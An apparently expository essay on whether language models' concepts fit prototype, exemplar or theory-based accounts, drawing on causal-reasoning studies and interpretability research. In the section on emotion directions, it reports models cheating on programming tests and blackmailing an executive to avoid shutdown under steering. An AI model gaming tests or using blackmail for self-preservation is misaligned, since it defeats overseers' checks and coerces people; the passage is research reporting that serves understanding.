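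Most of the models explained away more strongly than people, whose judgements shifted by only about 10 points out of 100. When nothing was known about the effect, most models also treated the two causes as independent, as the causal structure implies, whereas people thought one cause made the other more likely. Adding irrelevant sentences weakened explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

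The human figure may be too low. People answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have kept their answers near the middle. The models typed a number instead. The stories also give no probabilities, so there are no exact correct answers to compare with.

Dettki and colleagues also found that most models followed the stated links more rigidly than people did. They measured this by subtracting the fitted probability that unmentioned factors produce the effect from the average fitted strength of the stated causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum of 1, where the stated causes always produce the effect and nothing else does. People allowed for unmentioned causes. Neither approach is always better. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, a 2025 study with similar tasks, notes that its prompts did not specify whether the models should consider unmentioned causes.

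The results with random strings are good evidence that many models can reason from causal links they have just read. But the models were judging whether a cause was present, while the students in Rehder's original experiment were judging whether something belonged to a category. A model could reason well about the causes of flight and still classify birds by how much they look like robins. Researchers could test this by giving models Rehder's sixteen items under random names, with and without the causal links, and comparing the results with the students' 100.9 and 7.1.

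### Induction with invented properties

Category-based induction is the extension of a new fact from one category to another. Much of it needs no causal theory. For instance, Misra and colleagues found typicality effects in early language models that could come from similarity alone. They took their modest correlations as a sign that human-like category knowledge is hard to learn from text alone, but later models have come closer to people.

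In 2023, *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on a range of induction problems. GPT-3.5 missed many of the human patterns. GPT-4 reproduced most of them, but not people's tendency to sometimes find a conclusion weaker after hearing more evidence. For example, people told that flies have some property may think bees have it too, but become less sure about bees after learning that orangutans also have it. They may infer from the orangutans that the property has nothing to do with being an insect, which would be a simple case of reasoning about why something has a property.

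A test of causal knowledge needs questions where the right generalisation depends on the kind of property. Evan Heit and Joshua Rubinstein reported in 1994 that people extended facts about anatomy to hawks more readily from chickens than from tigers, but extended facts about feeding behaviour more readily from tigers. No single measure of similarity can produce both results, because hawks would have to be closer to chickens than to tigers for the first result and closer to tigers for the second.

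Invented properties can stop a model from answering such questions from memory. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) uses made-up words such as "daxable" and realistic inventions such as a "T9 hormone". The model is told that all bears, some bears or simply "bears" have the property, and is asked whether a particular bear has it. The test covers 100 categories, half of them animate, and includes only those for which the models had correctly answered 20 questions testing their knowledge. The paper studies how words like "all" and "some" affect generalisation, which doesn't require a theory of bears. Researchers could adapt the design by also telling the model that an infection or a gene causes the hormone, and checking whether the animals it generalises to depend on the cause.

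### Rogers and McClelland's reply

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland argued in their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition* that judgements can look theory-like without coming from a theory. Their précis of the book describes a small network that receives an item and a relation, such as *canary* and *can*, and learns to predict attributes such as *fly* and *sing*. The input code for a canary is no more similar to the code for a robin than to the code for a rose, so the network has to learn all the similarities between items from their attributes.

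Coherent covariation, the tendency of several attributes to occur together across many items, drives this learning. In one simulation, Rogers and McClelland gave the network sixteen items with six attributes each. Every attribute belonged to four items, so all were equally common. Half of the attributes came in bundles whose members always occurred together, while the rest were scattered. The network grouped the items by the bundled attributes and learned those first. Errors from bundled attributes push the weights in the same direction, while errors from scattered ones tend to cancel out.

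Rogers and McClelland ran another simulation that addresses Murphy and Medin's circularity problem. In the training data, size distinguished trees from flowers but not birds from fish, while brightness distinguished birds from fish but not trees from flowers. They tested the network on four new objects, one for each combination of size and brightness. The network grouped the objects by size if they had roots and by brightness if they had skin. It had learned which properties matter for which kind of thing without any causal knowledge to select them.

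Like the linear networks, this one made systematic mistakes during training. It still attributed leaves to pine trees after 150 corrections, because leaves occur with so many other attributes of plants. Rogers and McClelland suggest the same explanation for why children say that an echidna in a photograph can move "because it has feet", even though the children agree that they can't see any.

The network even learned to generalise different kinds of property differently. Rogers and McClelland taught it an invented property of maples, presented as something a maple can do, has or is. Early in training, the network extended all three versions to plants in general. Later, it still extended the "can do" version to all plants, but extended the "has" version only to other trees. A language model that passed a test like Heit and Rubinstein's could therefore have learned which items tend to share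 which kinds of property, without learning why.

The reply is weaker for the raccoon, because Rogers and McClelland didn't simulate the learning it depends on. They suggest that children learn from dressing up that a costume changes only appearances, and from caterpillars and tadpoles that animals can truly change as they grow. They argue that a network that keeps track of earlier events could learn the same, but the nearest simulation they cite is of a network that learned to keep representing an object hidden behind another. They also give little weight to the explanations people offer, since these often differ from what governs people's judgements. The same caution applies to explanations from a language model, which may have learned what a good explanation sounds like.

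### Covariation and causation

The usual objection is that covariation is not causation. Suppose that 40% of the animals in some group have strong wing muscles and fly, 40% have neither property, 10% have strong muscles but don't fly, and 10% fly without strong muscles. If strong muscles cause flight, an injection that strengthens every animal's muscles will raise the proportion that fly from 50% to 80%, but if flying builds muscles, the proportion will stay at 50%. The table of attributes is the same in both cases, so a network trained only on that table lacks the information to predict the injection's effect.

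Rogers and McClelland accept that people use causal knowledge, but deny that it differs in kind from other knowledge. They hold that a network can learn it from sequences of events. This answers part of the objection, since sequences can include what happened after someone intervened. Language models have an even richer source, because people write about experiments and often state explicitly what causes what.

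Rehder's experiment is harder to fit into Rogers and McClelland's account, because the students needed only a few sentences about causes and had no examples from which to learn how the attributes of Lake Victoria Shrimp vary together. A network that gradually adjusts its weights over many examples cannot work like this, though Rogers and McClelland do allow for temporary patterns of activation that use new information at once. Language models also use new causal links immediately when the variables are named with random strings, so their answers can't come from remembered covariation between those variables. They may still come from regularities in how people write about causes in general. Whether that counts as having a theory depends on the definition. Gopnik and Meltzoff's conditions also require the knowledge to change as counterevidence accumulates.

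Commentaries on the précis raised other problems. Opfer and Doumas (2008) argued that the network handles relations badly. People represent a relation such as *causes* as something that can hold between any two things. This predicts how quickly and widely children's concepts change, and the network failed to reproduce that speed and breadth. Marcus and Keil (2008), in *Concepts, correlations, and some challenges for connectionist cognition*, called the models "seriously underconstrained, importantly incomplete, and psychologically implausible". The random-string tests suggest that Opfer and Doumas's criticism applies less to modern language models, which can put a new pair of terms into a causal relation and draw conclusions from it.

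### Where the knowledge lies

Suppose a language model says that a robin with a broken wing is still an ordinary robin, and that it can't fly for a different reason than a penguin. The model's bird feature might respond differently to the two birds because earlier layers have taken the cause into account. Or the feature might respond less to anything that can't fly, while separate features for injury and anatomy correct the answer later. The model could give the same answers in both cases, but only in the first would the bird feature itself reflect causal knowledge.

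When a model reasons step by step, it can write "the wing is injured, so this is temporary" and then use that sentence as input for its answer, so part of the causal reasoning is in the text. Immediate answers rule this out, which makes them a better place to start looking for causal knowledge in the network. Even then, recording the bird feature during a correct answer would show only that it was active. Researchers would have to change its activation to learn whether the answer depends on it.

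## Interventions on features and the connections between them

Researchers intervene on a feature by changing its activation strength while the network is running, to see how later features and the output change. They can switch the feature off, push its value below zero, or add more of its direction to the activation vector, which they call steering.

Under theory-theory, what activates a feature and what the feature influences should reflect causes and effects in the world. For example, if the input describes a bird with a broken wing, a flight feature should become less active, which should in turn lead the model to predict that the bird will have trouble escaping from cats. Changing the feature should also change the model's explanations and predictions, not just its choice of words.

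*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known steering experiment, in which Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its usual maximum. When someone asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The feature clearly affects the output, but the experiment doesn't show that it does more than make words about the bridge more likely, which could have produced much the same answer.

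### The diagnosis circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing theory-theory with a medical question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, a description of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly elevated liver enzymes. The prompt allowed a question about only one other symptom, which the model had to name to complete the sentence.

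The most likely completions were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but several features for it were active. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, some to symptoms of the condition, and some to any text about it. Lindsey and colleagues treated these features as one group.

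They then traced how the network arrived at its answer. Features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated the preeclampsia features, which activated features for further signs of the disease, including the two in the model's answers. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, and everything else contributed much less. Features for diseases of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active.

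When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for further signs of the disease switched off too. The model's most likely question became one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. Because this question fits the other diagnosis that the network had represented, the suppression changed more than the model's wording.

However, activation in the circuit can run opposite to causation. Preeclampsia causes high blood pressure, but in the network the blood pressure features activate the preeclampsia features. The network goes from an effect to its cause, as a doctor does, and then from the cause to other effects. Pregnancy, by contrast, is a condition for having the disease. All these relations appear in the circuit in the same form, as one feature raising the activation of another.

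Prototype theory can also explain the result. The preeclampsia features may work like a weighted list of properties typical of patients with the disease. A patient description that matches enough of the list would activate the features, which would then fill in typical properties that the prompt hasn't mentioned. Rogers and McClelland's network filled in missing attributes like this after learning only which attributes occur together.

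The two accounts can predict different questions. Suppose 80% of patients with disease A and 80% of those with disease B feel tired, while 40% of patients with A and 5% of those with B have blurred vision. Filling in typical properties favours a question about tiredness. But someone trying to tell the diseases apart should ask about vision, because a yes multiplies the odds of A over B by eight. In the pregnancy case, visual disturbances are both a well-known sign of preeclampsia and a good way to distinguish it from gallbladder disease, so the model's answer fits both accounts.

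In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, the patient is a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. This is a good question because chest pain would point to acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, more than to heart failure. The features for heart failure received input from the features for breathlessness and swollen ankles, as expected, but the features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from the listed symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain is under each diagnosis.

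### Limits of the replacement model

To trace these circuits, Lindsey and colleagues used a second network that is easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes this replacement model, which substitutes a cross-layer transcoder for the original model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons. The transcoder's features can contribute directly to any later layer. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

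The replacement doesn't reproduce the original's activations exactly, so the researchers add the difference as an error term that they can't interpret. They also keep the original's attention pattern fixed for each prompt, so the circuit can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. This can hide an important step. When the model gave the opposite of "small", its antonym features seem to have worked partly by changing what the network attended to. If a model uses causal knowledge to decide which symptoms to attend to, the circuit wouldn't show that either.

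Interventions help because researchers carry them out in the original model. But some of the agreement between circuit and experiment is automatic, because the method holds activations in earlier layers at chosen values, which forces certain effects there to match the circuit. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output, such as the new question about appetite, as the most important evidence. Some interventions also have to be unnaturally strong. Making the model give a synonym instead of an antonym took six times the normal activation of the synonym features, and the network may not behave normally at that level.

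The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the cases they published were successes. The diagnosis circuit is good evidence that a model can work this way, but little evidence of how often models do.

### Circuits made of neurons

A transcoder might also impose a tidy structure that the original network lacks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) avoids this problem by tracing circuits through the network's own neurons. In its first task, Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". When the researchers set all but about 200 neurons to their average activations, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct form. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of the preference.

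Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active before it answered "Austin". Suppressing them and activating features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a similar question in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same groups as the features in Claude, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital".

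Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state for most of a set of 50 such questions.

Two models, studied through different units, therefore seem to take the same intermediate step, so the step is less likely to be an artifact of the transcoder. The match between the groups is weaker evidence, because people who had access to the earlier result selected and sorted the 23 neurons by hand.

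The Dallas circuit also shows why we shouldn't assume that every circuit encodes causal knowledge. The links from Dallas to Texas to Austin are geographical, not causal. Yet the circuit has the same form as the one for diagnosis, and suppressing its middle step also changes the answer in a sensible way. Such an experiment can show that a model reasons in steps, but those steps may not be about causes.

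### Similar features with different effects

Features that respond most strongly to nearly the same inputs can have different effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe two features that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to text about green, especially in code, and both directly make words for green more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the other did not change it.

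The two features had different effects because they connect to different later features. The one that changed the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connects to features for hex codes, which specify colours in web pages. Goel and colleagues therefore asked the model for the hex value of green, and this time suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

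They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a certain prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that feature. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
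|---|---|
| Strongest inputs | 0.457 |
| Strongest inputs and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Strongest inputs and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

The strongest inputs alone were barely better than guessing. Downstream features helped only modestly, and ten groups are too few for a precise estimate. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

The two green features look like the same concept if a concept is a summary of its best examples, but they are different concepts if a concept depends on what follows from it. The experiment favours identifying features by their role, though a prototype theorist could reply that the inputs that activate the features more weakly may differ too. It only weakly supports theory-theory in particular, because knowing when to write a colour as a hex code doesn't explain anything about the colour.

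### Emotion directions built from examples

Researchers can also build a direction from examples and then test whether the network uses it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) did this for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt it. The researchers averaged the activation vectors over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text.

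Each direction is by construction a prototype, or more precisely a contrast between one emotion's stories and the rest. This alone is not evidence for prototype theory, because researchers can compute an average whether or not the network uses it.

One test of what activates the emotion directions changed only the dose in a prompt. In the prompt, a user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" direction was more active for the larger dose, which is life-threatening, and the difference grew in later layers, once the network had combined the number with its context. So the activation depends on something like knowledge that the dose is harmful, though earlier layers may compute this and only pass the result to the emotion direction.

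Sofroniew and colleagues tested the directions' effects by having the model choose between pairs of activities while they steered its activations on the descriptions of some activities. Adding the "blissful" direction made the model prefer those activities, and adding the "hostile" direction made it avoid them. Across 35 directions, the size of this effect correlated at 0.85 with how well each direction's activation had tracked the model's preferences without steering.

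Steering also changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. The rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering toward it. In one example, the steered model cheated without any clear sign of desperation in its text, so the direction affects more than word choice.

Steering toward anger had a less regular effect. In one scenario, the model learns that it faces shutdown and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Mild steering made blackmail more common, but stronger steering made it less common. In the transcripts, a strongly steered model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage, which may explain the drop. This pattern is closer to what people expect of anger than a simple increase in angry language would be.

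*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) offers another interpretation, that the emotion directions are proxies for how the model represents situations. People use emotional language to describe situations such as repeatedly failing at an impossible task, so a direction built from emotional stories will partly overlap with the representation of the situation. Steering would work wherever the overlap is large, even if the model's knowledge is about situations and what people do in them. Researchers could separate emotion from situation by testing cases in which a character faces a hopeless task calmly.

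*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows that word associations are enough to detect an emotion in a story. Barenholtz took 709 stories about twelve emotions, written without naming the emotion, and represented each one by averaging fixed word vectors. Given one story with a certain emotion and one with a different emotion, directions built from these averages ranked the right story higher 84% to 88% of the time. The steering results matter because this comparison doesn't cover the effects of steering.

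A direction averaged over stories may also combine features with different roles. Goel and colleagues found several similar-looking features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Steering with one made the model resort to blackmail, and this feature's connections led to features about acting on desperation. Steering with the others didn't cause blackmail, and their connections led to features about merely discussing desperation.

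### Knowledge in features or in weights

These experiments raise the question of whether causal knowledge lies in a feature or in the weights that connect features. Beckmann and Queloz's account favours the weights. They treat features as concepts, because a feature represents the same thing under many descriptions, and they locate facts in the connections between features. In their simplified example, one large weight from a Golden Gate Bridge feature to an "in San Francisco" feature stores the bridge's location.

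They place principles at a level above facts, in circuits that work for a whole class of cases. Their main example is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock face. It first memorised the training examples, then developed a circuit that treats numbers as rotations, which also gave the right answers for new sums. This circuit unifies many facts, as a theory should, but the principle is mathematical and involves no causes.

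*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a 2022 intervention on a stored fact, in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model also output that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Changing one memorised sentence would not have had this wider effect. Budding counts the structure behind it as tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher Martin Davies. Something inside the network causes a range of related answers and helps to explain them, although the network has no written rule to look up.

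Theory-theorists who treat concepts as the terms of a theory can accept that the knowledge lies in the weights. For them, a preeclampsia feature need not contain any medical knowledge, just as the word "electron" contains no physics. Those who treat each concept as a small theory can't accept this so easily, because a feature's activation is a single number without parts.

Those who think concepts are small theories could reply that the concept is the feature together with its connections. They would then have to say which connections count. If all of them count, editing the location a model stores for the Eiffel Tower gives the model a new concept, although it seems more natural to say that the model has a false belief about the same tower. Theory-theorists who identify concepts by their relations face this problem too.

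Beckmann and Queloz distinguish conceptual connections, such as the one from *cat* to *mammal*, from factual ones, such as the one from the bridge to its city. This distinction could supply the missing boundary, but they acknowledge a long debate over how sharp it is. Preeclampsia is a difficult case because high blood pressure is both part of how doctors define the disease and one of its effects. A weight between the features for preeclampsia and high blood pressure would look the same whether it reflected the definition or the effect.

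### Several mechanisms at once

A model can also use several mechanisms at once to produce one answer, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of mechanisms. When Claude names Michael Jordan's sport, for example, the words "plays" and "sport" make sports in general more likely, while his name separately makes basketball more likely. Worse mechanisms can outweigh better ones. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but models still accept a valid argument less often when its premises are absurd, because other mechanisms respond to the content.

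A model's concept of a disease could combine a representation of a typical patient with some causal knowledge. This mix would make failed interventions hard to interpret. If suppressing a causal pathway leaves an answer unchanged, a pathway based on association may have produced the same answer. For example, when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, some connections run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas". So researchers need cases in which causal knowledge and association lead to different answers.

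### Testing whether a link encodes causation

The link between the blood pressure and preeclampsia features could reflect knowledge that the disease raises blood pressure, or only the fact that texts often mention the two together. We cannot tell which from the strength of the link. Goel and colleagues' measure of connections even takes into account how often two features are active together, which is a form of association.

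Researchers could first test existing models by telling them that the pregnant patient took a drug that raises blood pressure. In one version she takes it an hour before the reading, and in the other an hour after. The words are almost the same, but only the earlier dose can explain the reading. If the model uses causal knowledge, the preeclampsia features should be less active when she took the drug before the reading, even if the blood pressure features are equally active in both versions. If the model's question also changes, the researchers could restore the preeclampsia features to their higher level and check whether the original question returns.

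A stricter test would control what the model learns in training. Researchers could train two copies of a small language model on descriptions of invented animals that match the earlier wing-muscle example, in which half the animals have strong muscles, half fly, and 80% of the strong-muscled ones fly. The training text for one copy would also include the claim that strong muscles cause flight, and the text for the other would include the claim that flying builds muscles. Each text would also describe experiments that fit its claim.

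The researchers would then describe interventions that neither copy had read about, such as a muscle implant or clipping a young animal's wings. If no other cause affects both properties, the right predictions are:

| Information about an animal | Prediction | If muscles cause flight | If flying builds muscles | From association alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has strong muscles | It flies | 80% | 80% | 80% |
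| An implant gave it strong muscles | It flies | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| It does not fly | It has strong muscles | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Someone clipped its wings when it was young | It has strong muscles | 50% | 20% | 20% |

If both copies predict an 80% chance of flight after the implant and a 20% chance of strong muscles after the clipping, they have learned only the association. If each copy predicts correctly for its own world, the researchers can look for the connections that produce those predictions.

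The strong-muscle feature might be equally active whether the muscles are natural or come from an implant, so a fixed link from it to a flight feature would not be enough to distinguish the two cases. In the copy that learned that flying builds muscles, something else, perhaps a feature for human interference, has to weaken the link after an implant. Suppressing that feature should raise this copy's prediction of flight from 50% to about 80%, while leaving the other copy's prediction at 80%. The causal knowledge would then lie in how at least three features interact, so recording any one of them alone could not reveal it.

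## What depends on which theory is right

The philosopher Edouard Machery, in *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2010), argues that the question of which theory describes what people's concepts are is badly posed. The same question arises for neural networks, where researchers have found traces of all three theories.

### Machery's case against "concept"

Machery separates two meanings of "concept". For philosophers, a concept of triangles is typically whatever allows someone to have beliefs and desires about triangles. Psychologists want to explain how people sort things, generalise and understand words. Machery defines a concept of dogs, in the psychologists' sense, as the information about dogs that people keep in long-term memory and use by default in most of these tasks.

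"By default" means the information comes to mind in every context. Lawrence Barsalou reported in 1982 that people confirmed that skunks stink about equally fast whether they had read about a skunk stinking up a neighbourhood or a skunk under a willow. They were slower to confirm that a roof can be walked on, unless the sentence mentioned a repairman on the roof. So stinking is part of the concept of a skunk, while being walkable is only background knowledge about roofs.

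Machery argues that people usually have several concepts of the same thing, such as a prototype of dogs, a set of remembered dogs and a theory of dogs, and that they often use each in a separate mental process. Psychologists had tried to refute rival theories by finding effects that only their own theory could explain. This works only if all concepts are of one kind. If people have all three kinds, each theory can be right about the effects it explains.

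A prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory could still be three parts of one concept. Machery treats two bodies of information as separate concepts if using one doesn't make the other easier to retrieve, or if they lead to conflicting judgements that the person considers equally authoritative. Someone may picture grandmothers with grey hair but accept that a young-looking woman with a grandchild is a grandmother. The person trusts the definition over the picture, so both can belong to one concept.

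Machery suggests that people who agree with both "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit" have two concepts of tomato. When he and Seppälä asked people about pairs of sentences like these, between 20% and 80% of participants agreed with both, depending on the pair. The evidence is weak because "in a sense" invites people to look for a second meaning, and Machery admits that he has no clear evidence of what they would say without that phrase.

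He concludes that concepts are not a natural kind, meaning a class whose members share many scientifically important properties for a causal reason, as samples of water do. He therefore recommends that psychologists consider dropping the word "concept" and speaking only of prototypes, exemplars and theories.

### Pluralists and hybrid theorists

Daniel Weiskopf (2009) agrees that no single kind of representation explains all the evidence. In his pluralist view, people have several kinds of concept, and the context determines which one they use. But he wants to keep the word "concept". In *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, a commentary on Machery's book, he argues that concepts belong together because of what they do, above all because they combine freely with one another. Vision may also use prototypes, but those don't combine freely, and he thinks psychologists need the word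 "concept" to state the difference. Machery finds this criterion arbitrary because it implies that a creature that could combine nearly all its knowledge, but not all, would have no concepts.

Hybrid theorists hold that a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory are parts of one concept. In a commentary on Machery's book, Chad Gonnerman and Jonathan Weinberg object that his test would split even a set of remembered dogs into separate concepts, because recalling different dogs on different occasions can lead to different judgements. Machery replies that the judgement supported by more remembered dogs might override the other, but says there isn't enough evidence to tell. *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids* defends a combination of the pluralist and hybrid views.

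David Danks has proved that the mathematically precise versions of all three theories can be written as graphical models, which consist of variables and the links between them. The three apparent kinds of concept might therefore be special cases of one kind. But this framework, like the kernel formula for trained networks, is too general to determine which special case a particular network uses.

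Suppose a language model has a direction close to the average bird, a set of features for individual birds that it read about often, and a circuit that uses the reason a bird cannot fly to predict what else it can do. Each camp would classify this model differently:

| View | Classification | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Machery | Three separate representations of birds | Activating one doesn't activate the others, and the model stands by conflicting answers |
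| Pluralism | Three concepts of birds | Each combines with other concepts, and different prompts bring different ones into use |
| Hybrid theory | One concept with three parts | Activating one activates the others, and one overrides the rest when they conflict |

The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "concept", but the results in the last column don't depend on how the word is used. They should be easier to get from a network than from a person, because researchers can activate one of a network's representations directly.

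Safa Zaki and Joe Cruz worry that a theory with three systems could explain almost any result. Machery answers that his view makes a prediction of its own, that people should be slower or less consistent when their systems disagree. A standard transformer does the same amount of computation for every token, so researchers testing this prediction in one would have to look for less consistent answers rather than slower ones.

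### The pet fish problem

Weiskopf's emphasis on combination raises an old problem for prototypes. In 1981, Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that a guppy is a poor example of a pet and of a fish, but a very good example of a pet fish. The usual rule for combining graded categories gives an item the smaller of its two grades, so a guppy could never be a better example of a pet fish than it is of a pet or a fish.

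In the 1990s, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued more generally that concepts cannot be prototypes, because prototypes, unlike concepts, don't combine. People understand phrases they have never heard before, so the meaning of a phrase must come from its parts and how they are put together. But a typical pet is something like a dog and a typical fish is something like a trout, and neither suggests a typical pet fish, such as a goldfish.

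James Hampton replied that people build a new prototype for the phrase. They pool the attributes of both parts and weight each attribute by its importance to both. They keep any attribute that is necessary for either part and drop any that is impossible for either. So a pet fish lives in water, because fish must, and isn't taken for walks, because fish can't walk. In his commentary on Machery's book, Hampton adds that people also draw on examples they know, so the idea that a pet fish lives in a bowl can come from remembered goldfish. He says they also use background theory to check that the result is coherent.

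Fodor and Lepore could answer that knowledge about bowls still isn't part of the concepts *pet* and *fish*. This objection matters if a concept must contribute the same thing to every phrase, as they require, but less if the aim is to predict what people think of when they hear "pet fish", as the psychologists want to do.

The problem applies directly to networks, because the linear representation hypothesis treats an activation vector as a sum of features. Suppose a model has a pet feature and a fish feature with these strengths:

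| Animal | Pet | Fish | Smaller value | Sum | Sum minus 5, cut off at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Dog | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Salmon | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Adding the two feature strengths gives the guppy a higher score for *pet fish* than for either *pet* or *fish*, which taking the smaller strength cannot do. But the sum also scores a dog nearly as high as a guppy. A later feature that adds the two strengths and has a bias of −5 responds only to the guppy. This can fail in a passage entirely about pets, where a dog might activate the pet feature at 7, score 2 and beat the guppy.

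Simply adding the two features is therefore not enough. As Hampton's account explains, some attributes have to cancel others, and some have to come from outside the two features. Bolik and colleagues found that features disappear when adjectives join a noun, which may partly reflect this kind of adjustment.

Exemplar theory predicts that the phrase "pet fish" brings to mind stored cases that are both pets and fish, such as goldfish. This easily explains why people associate pet fish with bowls, but it explains little about phrases with few or no stored cases, such as "pet octopus". Theory-theory predicts that people interpret such phrases using what they know about keeping animals. They can infer that a pet octopus needs a tank with a secure lid because an octopus can squeeze through small openings, even though lids are typical of neither pets nor octopuses.

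Researchers could test this by steering a model with each feature alone and then with both. Suppose the pet feature raises the log odds of the word "bowl" by 1, the fish feature raises them by 2, and the two together raise them by 5. The extra 2 comes from the combination. If such effects appear only for familiar combinations, the model probably relies on stored cases. If they also appear for new combinations and match what reasoning about those combinations would predict, it probably uses something closer to a theory. The test would need pairs of unrelated features as a control, because the network's nonlinear layers can produce extra effects that have nothing to do with meaning.

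Adding features together also loses information about how they combine. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* can be active both in a model that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Similarly, the sum of features for two people and two countries doesn't specify who lives where. He describes work by Feng and Steinhardt suggesting that vectors for things that belong together share values in a special part of the activation space. None of the three theories was designed to explain this kind of binding, so even a complete account of individual features would leave out part of what a model represents about birds.

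### Ignorance and error

Another argument concerns what a concept is about. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued against the idea that a word refers to whatever best fits what the speaker associates with it. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm", he was talking about elms. Kripke's example was Giuseppe Peano, whom many people know only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, although Richard Dedekind discovered them first. Someone who says that Peano discovered them is making a false claim about Peano, even though the description fits Dedekind.

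Suppose a child has seen only penguins and thinks of a typical bird as an upright animal that swims and cannot fly. Her belief that birds cannot fly is false because it is about birds, including robins. If her concept referred to whatever fits her prototype, the belief would be true. It would also be true if her concept referred to whatever resembles her stored examples, since all of them are penguins. Theories can be wrong too, as when people thought that whales were fish.

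Machery distinguishes what a concept refers to from what people classify under it. People sometimes mistake a wolf for a dog, which would be impossible if their concept of dogs referred to everything they classified as one. He notes that on several theories of reference, a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory can all refer to dogs, even when they lead to different classifications of a particular animal. If so, finding out which of the three a network uses doesn't settle what its features refer to.

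Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. In a network, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space, and the content is what it represents, such as cats. They ask what makes a vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, which is an open question in philosophy. Knowing which inputs activate the direction most strongly isn't enough to answer it.

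A feature that responds at 5 to robins and 0.5 to penguins could be a bird feature with a poor prototype rather than a garden-bird feature. But the same argument could defend any label, since someone could equally call it a brick feature that makes many mistakes. To say that a feature makes mistakes, we need evidence about its content that doesn't come only from the activations we are trying to interpret.

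The feature's effects are one source of evidence about its content. If strengthening the feature makes a model predict feathers and eggs even in a passage about the Antarctic, "bird" is the better label. If the model instead mentions lawns and bird feeders, "garden bird" is better. The effects can also be skewed, so they don't define the content.

A network's environment may matter too. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. People there would be thinking about that liquid, not water, even if their brains were just like ours. Chalmers notes that if this is right, what an AI system represents probably depends on its environment as well as its internal computations. A language model's main link to birds is what people have written about them, much as Putnam's link to elms depended on people who could recognise them.

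### Features that may not be concepts

Chalmers also doubts that every interpretable feature is a concept. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic. But a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this feature may correspond to a behavioural tendency. Other features may correspond to whole propositions, such as that some code is unsafe, or to attitudes such as uncertainty.

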